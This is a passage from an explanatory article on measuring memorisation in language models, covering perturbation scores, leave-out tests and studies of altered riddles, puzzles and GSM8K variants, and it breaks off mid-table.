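Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which lowers the baseline. If a model solves half of the puzzles with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, and an edit leaves each puzzle as hard as it was, the expected score is 0.09, although average accuracy is 0.5. In general, the expected score is p(1 − p), where p is now the average probability, minus the variance of the probabilities across puzzles. For a model of this kind, p(1 − p) is therefore an upper limit on the expected score, but the score can exceed it if the edits make the puzzles harder.

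The remedy is to apply the same edits to puzzles the model has never seen. Suppose the model in the worked example solves any new puzzle with probability 0.6, and gets 90% of the familiar ones right because it memorised them. Its LiMem on unseen puzzles would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so two-thirds of its score of 0.36 on the familiar puzzles would have nothing to do with memorisation. Xie and colleagues compared training and test puzzles in this way, and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles.

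Changes in accuracy can also distort comparisons between stages of training. *Logic-RL* (2025) used LiMem to compare two ways of training a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. Fine-tuning quickly raised LiMem on the training puzzles but only slightly improved accuracy on new ones. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on new puzzles, while LiMem barely rose or fell. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning leads to memorisation and reinforcement learning to generalisation.

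Part of this pattern could come from how the score is calculated. On puzzles with three to seven people, reinforcement learning raised the model's average accuracy from 17% to 91%. Applying p(1 − p) to the accuracy at each puzzle size and averaging gives about 0.12 before training and 0.08 after. A model that had memorised nothing could therefore also have shown a drop in score. The higher accuracy on new puzzles is better evidence that the model learned to reason, and it doesn't depend on LiMem.

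### Two further measures

#### The paired difference in accuracy

The paired difference is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the edited versions of the same questions. Unlike LiMem, it also counts the puzzles that a model misses at first and solves after the edit. The worked example could look like this:

| | Edited version solved | Edited version missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
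| Original solved | 54 | 36 |
| Original missed | 6 | 4 |

The model solves 90 of the 100 original puzzles and 60 of the edited versions, so the paired difference is 30 percentage points. An unreliable model that had memorised nothing would lose about as many puzzles as it gained after the edits, so its paired difference would be close to zero whatever its accuracy. With so few puzzles, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 11 points either way.

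Harder edits still push the difference up, so it too needs a comparison with unseen questions. Huang and colleagues could attempt one because MATH has a public training set, which developers often use, and a separate test set. These are two of their results for simple edits:

| Model | Source of the problem | Original | Edited | Paired difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath-13B | Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 25.0 points |
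| MetaMath-13B | Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | −2.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training set | 62.8% | 57.3% | 5.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test set | 67.0% | 60.0% | 7.0 points |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did well only on original problems from the training set, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about as much on problems from the test set as on those from the training set, so exposure to the training set does not explain its losses. The edited problems may have been slightly harder for it, or it may have been trained on the test set, which is also public. Chance could play a part too, since 7 points on the test set is 8 problems.

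#### The share of errors that repeat the old answer

Accuracy shows how often a model fails an edited question but not what it answers instead. When an edit changes the correct answer, researchers can count how many of the model's wrong answers match the original correct answer. If the model in the worked example gives the original answer to 30 of the 40 edited puzzles it misses, the share is 75%. This measure suits *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that many of their errors were stock solutions to the original puzzles.

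The percentage depends on which problems are included in the total. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report their 32% as a share of all edited problems, including those the model solved. Calculated this way, the figure in the worked example would be 30% instead of 75%.

How often a wrong answer matches the old answer by chance also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If a question has only two possible answers, every error after the edit repeats the old answer. A knights-and-knaves puzzle with two people has four possible answers, so a model that errs at random gives the old answer in a third of its errors. With eight people there are 256 possible answers, and a match by chance is very unlikely.

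A model that gives the original answer to an edited problem may not be recalling it. In one of the problems that Huang and colleagues edited, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting round a table to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version they present in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It may have recalled the original solution, but anyone who overlooked the order would also calculate 1/12. The model failed 10 of 20 attempts at this problem, and the researchers attributed 30% of the failures to this mistake.

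Reading a model's working can help separate recall from carelessness, but it is slow. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of its errors on those versions. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to over 60%.

### When the leave-out test gives a different result

A riddle that a thousand websites have copied is like the train problem with its 300 near-duplicates. Removing one copy from the training data changes so little that the leave-out score is near zero, even if the model fails an altered version of the riddle.

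Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. 1,000 records were unique, and the other 500 were 100 questions in five versions each, one with the true answer and four with one token of the answer changed. Counterfactual memorisation, measured here by how much training on a record reduced the model's prediction error, averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers much more closely for records with near-duplicates, with an average overlap with the true answer of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

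To spot such cases, they divided the influence of each record's most influential training example by that of the second most influential. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, where several texts had almost the same effect. If a record has a low leave-out score and a ratio close to 1, the model may therefore still have memorised it from other copies.

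For a question that a model answers correctly in its original form, the two tests can combine in four ways:

| | Model solves the altered version | Model fails the altered version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High leave-out score** | It learned the method from this text | It stored the answer from this text |
| **Leave-out score near zero** | It learned the method from other texts | It stored the answer from many copies, or the alteration made the question harder |

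These are the likeliest explanations, not the only ones. The tests may also differ because only the perturbation test examines one particular model.

#### Removing every copy

A researcher could remove all the copies of the riddle at once. If G is the set of copies and x is the riddle, the score becomes:

> mem(G, x) = E<sub>S ⊇ G</sub>[ M(A(S), x) ] − E<sub>S ∩ G = ∅</sub>[ M(A(S), x) ]

The first term covers models trained on every copy of the riddle, and the second covers models trained on none. The researcher has to include or exclude the copies as a group, because a random quarter of the data would practically never miss all thousand of them. The score measures how much the model's success on the riddle depends on having been trained on it at all. If the score is near zero, the model could have solved the riddle from what it learned elsewhere.

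As with the train problem, the researcher would also have to test the models on an altered version to tell a learned method from a stored answer. If training on the copies raises accuracy by 50 points on the original and by 5 on the altered version, 45 of the 50 points depend on the familiar form. The MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues used this design.

Finding every copy of a passage is hard because some copies are inexact. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete word for word from the first. They deleted all exact copies of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them. They searched the data for a random sample of the passages the new model could still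 complete and found near-duplicates of every one.

They then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model could still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. But a filter this strict also deletes a lot of unrelated text that happens to contain a common phrase. Riddles are even harder to filter, because someone can retell one without reusing five words in a row. A search broad enough to find every retelling would probably also remove other riddles with the same trick, so the new model would lose practice in the method as well as the stored answer.

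## Do models give the old answer to a slightly changed puzzle?

Famous riddles and logic puzzles suit perturbation tests well. Many websites print them with their solutions, so they are almost certainly in a large model's training data, and changing a word or a number is often enough to make the published solution wrong. Researchers who made such changes in 2025 and 2026 found that models often gave the old answer or reused parts of the old solution. Almost every model scored lower on the altered puzzles than on the originals, but the drops ranged from about 10 points to more than 60, and some test designs exaggerated them.

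### Making a hard puzzle easy

The unpuzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* began as 97 well-known puzzles from Wikipedia and puzzle websites. Researchers at Google DeepMind edited each one by hand, changing as little text as possible, until the answer was obvious.

One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

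The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons became maroon, the purple and yellow counts would both be zero. But those counts start 2 apart, and changes of 3 can never reduce that difference to zero. The other two pairs of colours start 2 and 4 apart, so the chameleons can't all become purple or yellow either.

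The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered no. Its attempted proof used remainders after division by 3 and gave 47 a remainder of 1 instead of 2. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but only because the usual proof of impossibility did not rule out maroon. Its answer did not mention pairing the purple chameleons with the yellow ones.

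Four people marked the models' answers to all 97 pairs:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Paired difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 points |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 points |
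| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 points |

The four reasoning models (o3, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had the highest scores on the unpuzzles, but reasoning models can still make the same kind of mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes one that was told a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, concluded that this could not be meant literally, and calculated how fast the rabbits would multiply.

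The researchers read eight models' solutions to the unpuzzles and found that between 73% and 91% of each model's wrong solutions contained steps or assumptions that belonged only to the original puzzle. Depending on the model, between 14 and 40 of the 97 solutions were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. The researchers left o3 and DeepSeek-R1 out of this count because they often gave only a final answer, but when these two were wrong, they usually gave the original puzzle's answer.

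In one unpuzzle, four people with supplies want to cross a river. Together they weigh 290 kg, and the boat holds 300 kg instead of the original 100 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was under the limit, and then planned five crossings anyway.

### The same puzzle in a new setting

The researchers also moved 64 unpuzzles to a new setting, which helps to show how much the familiar text contributes to the models' errors. One version replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off just as the purple and yellow chameleons did, but the text no longer looks like the famous puzzle.

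All nine models in this comparison did better on the moved versions than on the unpuzzles. The gain ranged from 5 percentage points for o3 (75% to 80%) to 19 for GPT-4o (33% to 52%). Five points on 64 puzzles is about three puzzles, so o3's gain could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all nine models improved. If the models had failed on the unpuzzles only because they lacked the skill, changing the setting should have made little difference.

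The design favours this result. People writing unpuzzles were told to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try a different edit if they did not, so edits that the models answered correctly tended to drop out. Each moved version, by contrast, had to be one that its own writer could solve, which tended to raise scores on that set. Both filters therefore widen the gap between the two sets. The effect is probably real, since GPT-4o gained the most and wrote none of the moved versions, but its size is uncertain. The scores in the table also overstate how often these models would fail on trivial edits not chosen for their difficulty.

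The moved versions also show that familiar wording does not explain every failure. GPT-4o still failed 48% of them and o1 failed 41%, although the answers were meant to be obvious. DeepSeek-R1 failed 33% of the unpuzzles and 27% of the moved versions, so changing the setting reduced its failure rate by less than a fifth. Some of the remaining failures may involve memory, because a model can recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football fans. Others are probably unrelated to the original puzzles.

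On these 64 puzzles, o3 scored 75% on the unpuzzles and 73% on the originals, so its 13-point drop on the full set did not appear. The scoring must have differed between the two comparisons, because a model that solves 87.6% of 97 puzzles must solve at least 81% of any 64 of them.

### One changed condition

An edit can also make the old method fail without making the puzzle trivial. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made such edits to simple problems, mostly at elementary-school level. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected the originals from the internet, mainly brain-teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a condition in each. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, because Yan and colleagues thought models already handled new numbers well.

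In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They close the gap at 130 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong both in Chinese and in an English translation. The English failure is weaker evidence, because the translation says the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars approaching each other.

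Yan and colleagues gave the text problems to 23 models, five times each. On average, scores fell by 52 points:

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.3% | 13.2% |

Models that did better on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones (correlation 0.72). But the best and worst models were 51 points apart on the originals and only 17 points apart on the altered problems, so most of the stronger models' advantage disappeared when a condition changed.

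The change made 32 of the altered text problems unsolvable. One asks the solver to find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance. No model recognised more than 14% of these problems as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 3%. A model that always tries to produce a solution would fail them even if it had never seen the originals, so failing them is weak evidence of memorisation. But these problems don't account for the overall result, because o1 would still have solved only about 34% of the altered problems without them.

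The image problems gave a similar result. Many show a famous optical illusion but change the question so that the usual explanation no longer answers it. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91% to 18%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 58% to 34%. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models with the largest drops often named the illusion in their answers, while the Claude models usually did not. Naming it helped with the original question but seems to have drawn attention away from the changed one.

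RoR-Bench has no counterpart to the moved unpuzzles, and Yan and colleagues did not test people. The altered problems may be trickier than the originals for any reader, so the 52 points are better read as an upper limit on the effect of familiar wording.

Models can also give the old answer to a changed version of a well-known maths puzzle. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a variant in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

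### Stock solutions and faulty steps

*PHANTOM RECALL* examined models' errors more closely. Researchers at Arizona State University changed the conditions, numbers or other details of 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants, each with a new answer. They tested eleven models, six commercial and five open. The commercial models solved between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3) of the variants. The open models, which were much smaller, solved between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B). The paper describes the models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near perfect and says that people did better than the models on the variants, but it gives no figures for either, so the size of the models' drop in accuracy is unknown.

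In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each sets off along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all go the same way, so the chance of a collision is zero, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. A reader could take the odd wording for a misprint, and one model wrote that it had interpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random.

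In a second, more telling example, the original riddle offers a condemned man a choice of three deadly rooms, one of them full of lions that have not eaten for three years. That room is safe because the lions must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days, but the same three families of models still chose that room, explaining that the lions would be dead or too weak to do harm after three days without food. The variant's intended answer, a room where the fire is in a fireplace, is debatable. But lions do not starve in three days, and the models' explanation most likely came from the original riddle.

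To find out where reasoning broke down, the researchers divided 50 solutions by the open models into single steps. About half of the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third contained a failure. When a step started from a faulty premise, the most common problems were these:

- The premise was true but not enough to support the conclusion (24–27% of premise errors, depending on the model).
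- The model assumed something that the puzzle did not say (21–23%).
- The model distorted or invented a clue (18–22%).

These categories show which step failed, but not whether memory caused the failure. A model that had never seen the ant puzzle could also misread a clue. The sorting was also rough, since GPT-4o did it and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. Answers such as the one about the lions are better evidence of recall, because the error makes sense only as part of the old solution.

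Longer reasoning did not always lead to better answers. When Qwen was wrong, it wrote 51 steps on average, compared with 5 for Llama. The researchers call this over-elaboration, and they list it and recall of stock solutions as the two main kinds of failure.

### Warning the model

If a model can solve the altered puzzle but is not reading it carefully, a warning might fix the problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* tested a prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, list what it said, solve it step by step and check the result. The prompt also told them not to use memorised solutions or assume anything the puzzle didn't state. All five open models improved, by between 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). Those gains equal 7 and 15 more puzzles solved out of 149. Even with the prompt, Qwen, the best of the five, missed 44% of the variants.

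Yan and colleagues recovered only about 5 of the 52 points by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should take the wording literally. They also gave nine of the models worked examples before each altered problem. When the example was the original problem with its solution, scores rose by 5 points on average, so the models usually missed the difference even when they could compare the two versions directly. When the examples were five other altered problems with their solutions, scores rose by 10 points. The model o1 gained the most from these five examples, rising from 30% to 44%, still only about half its score on the original problems.

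Warnings therefore help, but much less than they would if inattention were the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Pro to read literally also lowered its score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem had not defined fairness.

### Riddles without a trick

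None of these experiments gives scores for people on the same altered puzzles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested both people and models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

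Nine models answered each of the 60 riddles ten times and gave a one-sentence explanation. The paper states that no model used a thinking mode, which the researchers switched off for Qwen3.5, and that the other models ran at default settings. The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each, three original and three altered, with no time limit. An answer counted as correct if it resolved the riddle logically, even if it was not the standard one. For example, one acceptable answer was that the cowboy could have arrived at midnight on Sunday and left in the morning.

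The models and the people showed opposite patterns. Models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts. The table also shows how many of the original riddles each model could recite almost word for word:

| Model | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Riddles nearly recited |
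| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Besides these raw scores, Fascendini and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for differences in riddle difficulty. By that estimate, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

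The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy, but not that people resist a familiar answer better than models do. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, which removed only eight of 600. Nearly all the participants were therefore seeing the riddles for the first time and had no old answer to repeat, whereas the models had probably read many of them. A fairer comparison would test people who know the originals well.

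When models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of their errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. This figure covers any such reasoning, whether the model invented a new trick or repeated the old solution, so the share of errors that matched the old answer could be much lower.

One might also argue that looking for a trick is reasonable, because a short story that ends with "How is this possible?" nearly always has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that this would not change their conclusion, because the model would still be responding to how the question looks instead of what it means. That is a good reply if the concern is whether the model can be trusted with a new problem. But the objection still matters for memorisation, because a model could learn to expect tricks from riddles in general without memorising any particular one.

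### Reciting a riddle and solving its altered version

Another test by Fascendini and colleagues helps to distinguish memory of a particular riddle from a general tendency to treat puzzles as tricks. They gave each model the first 40% of the words of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, a form of verbatim extraction. They scored how closely the continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or above as nearly recited. All nine models could recite a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles that no model could recite.

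The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The study expresses this as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which they are multiplied when something else changes. Here the change is an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, in how closely the model recited the riddle:

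| Riddle | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Effect on a 50% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.43 | 1.10 to 1.84 | Rises to about 59% |
| Altered | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.90 | Falls to about 43% |

The analysis accounted for differences in model accuracy and riddle difficulty. Greater ability should raise the chance of success on both versions, so it does not explain why the two effects went in opposite directions. A general expectation of tricks does not explain this either, because it would apply equally to riddles that a model could recite and riddles that it could not. Memory of the particular riddle explains both effects. The completion test is therefore some of the best evidence from the puzzle experiments that familiar text itself causes errors, although it is still a correlation. Only training models with and without the riddles could show the cause directly.

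The effect is also modest compared with the average drop of 34 points. Qwen3.5 recited only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but still lost 23 points on the altered versions. It closely paraphrased many others, so it may have learned those riddles without memorising their exact words. A general tendency to look for tricks could also account for some of the loss.

A model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles, yet one lost 63 points and the other 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study does not establish why. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 solved slightly fewer altered riddles than the older GPT-4.1. The study came out in June 2026, and there appears to be no published retest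 on the models released since.

### When the old answer is still correct

In all of these experiments, a model that gives the old answer is usually wrong. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) instead removed some of the clues from published logic puzzles with a single solution, so that the old solution was still correct but others were too. A model that remembered the old solution could therefore give it and still be right.

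Three models, Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo and gpt-oss-20b, showed no preference for the old answer. The researchers first forecast how often each model would give the old answer if its choice depended only on how it searched through the possibilities. The actual shares differed from the forecasts by at most 0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of 5 or 6 points. The models tended to favour the same answer as one another, but it was the old answer in only 39 of 119 cases (33%). Choosing at random among the valid answers would have produced about 42%.

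The result is evidence against the idea that models generally fall back on a published solution, but it is weaker evidence about famous riddles. Nobody knows whether these three models had seen the puzzles in training, and a logic puzzle on one website is far less familiar than a riddle that thousands of people have copied.

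## Does accuracy in mathematics fall when the names and numbers change?

A short program can give a school mathematics problem new names and numbers and work out the new answer, whereas riddles have to be altered by hand. The program can produce thousands of variants that need the same method as the original. In most studies since 2024, many small models did worse on these variants, usually by less than 10 points, while the strongest models lost little or nothing. Some of the losses could have been due to chance, and some occurred because the new problems used larger numbers.

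### Templates from 100 school problems

The best-known experiment used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only basic arithmetic, and by mid-2024 leading models solved over 95% of them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules for filling them. In a template for the train problem, the number of passengers would have to be even so that half of them could get off.

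The researchers filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 5,000 variants, which they arranged in 50 sets that each matched the original 100 problems. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-preview, and began every prompt with eight worked examples. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that had no bearing on the answer. These are some of the results:

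| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
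| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The researchers counted 21 of the 25 models as doing better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to the original ones. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them most. Scores also varied between sets of variants, with a gap between the best and worst sets of more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

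Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised, much more broadly, that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

The irrelevant clause caused the largest losses in accuracy, which made this conclusion look strong. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved variants of the same problem without the clause generally did not help.

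These losses provide little evidence about memory for particular questions, however. The researchers added the clause to templates that already had new names and numbers, so the questions were equally unfamiliar with or without it. GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% therefore cannot have come from losing a question it had memorised. A more likely cause is a habit of using every number, learned from school problems, which seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use. Such a habit is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that predicts the right answer rather than on the intended skill.

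A few of the added clauses are also debatable. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" part of the purchase. Both o1 models left out the donated items, and a person might well do the same.

### How far chance can move a score

A test of 100 questions measures accuracy only roughly. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving any question of a certain kind. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the score and the true 85%, is:

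> √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6 percentage points

Scores often vary by up to about two standard errors by chance, so this model could score anywhere from 78% to 92% with no change in ability. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so this range may be too narrow.

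Chance also accounts for much of the variation between sets. Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.1% on the variants. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, its scores on different sets would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points, because the model solved some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. With a standard deviation of that size, a 12-point gap between the best and worst of 50 sets is to be expected.

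Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop and found it significant for the overwhelming majority of models. They tested whether the average score on the 50 sets differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But the original score comes from only 100 answers, so it has a standard error too. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and argued for a test that allows for error in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions.

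In their view, success at a school problem should depend on whether the solver understands it, not on chance, so changing a child's name in the problem should not change the result. Gemma-2-9B often solved one version of a problem and failed another that differed only in names.

The complaint is reasonable, but, as with LiMem, unreliability alone doesn't establish memorisation. A consistent advantage for the original wording would suggest memorisation, and researchers need an accurate score on the original problems to measure that advantage.

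### Testing the drop again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a method that accounts for the templates.

Results on variants of the same template are correlated, because if a problem is hard for a model, most of its 50 variants will be hard too. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27B got the original and all 50 variants right or got them all wrong. Treating all 5,000 variants as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 points at 85% accuracy. If all the variants of a template always shared one result, they would provide only as much information as 100 questions, and the standard error would be 3.6 points. The actual standard error is between these two figures.

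A mixed-effects model handles this by estimating two things together. One is a separate baseline for each template, which reflects how hard that problem is for the language model. The other is a single shift, the same for every template, for being a variant instead of the original:

> log-odds of a correct answer = baseline of the template + shift (variants only)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of success. On this scale, each problem's baseline and the shift from new names and numbers can be added together. Statisticians call the baselines random effects and the shift a fixed effect. If the shift is clearly negative, new names and numbers lower the chance of success even after allowing for how hard each problem is.

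To gauge the uncertainty in each shift, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and estimated the shift again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model and called a shift significant if it had the same sign in at least about 97.5% of the repetitions.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, with drops of between 6.9 and 20.3 points. Some of these may be false alarms, because 20 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce one on average. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop was still significant. Długosz and colleagues still examined all eight because they wanted to know why particular models fail.

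The other 12 models may also have been affected, although their changes were not statistically significant. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With 100 original problems, a drop of that size in any one model can easily fail to reach significance. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would do worse on the variants without having memorised anything.

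Some of the published figures also look wrong. In five cases, the table gives a model and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the variants, which suggests a copying error. It also shows Gemma-7B's accuracy falling from 50% to 25.6%, the largest drop in the table, but in the repeat the model scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

### The variants had larger numbers

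Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in their variants close to the original ones. They widened the ranges slightly because some templates could not otherwise produce 50 valid problems, but they judged that the numbers had not become much larger overall. Długosz and colleagues extracted all the whole numbers written as digits and found a clear shift towards larger ones in the variants. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that at the cut-off where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

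Larger numbers can make a problem harder even when the method stays the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this by looking at the calculations in the answers of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants, which they took as evidence that arithmetic was not the cause. But small differences add up over several steps. In an answer with four calculations, this one would lower accuracy by about 2 points if any error made the final answer wrong, compared with the same model's total drop of 3.4 points in the repeat.

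To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to their analysis. For each problem, they took the base-10 logarithm of every number and added the results, so that an extra digit in any number raises the total by about one. The train problem, with 84 and 15, scores 1.9 + 1.2 = 3.1, and a version with 840 passengers would score 4.1. For four of the eight models, higher totals went with significantly lower accuracy. Once the analysis allowed for number size, the difference between originals and variants remained significant in only four of the eight:

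| Model | Original problems | Variants | Significant after allowing for number size? | Suggested explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
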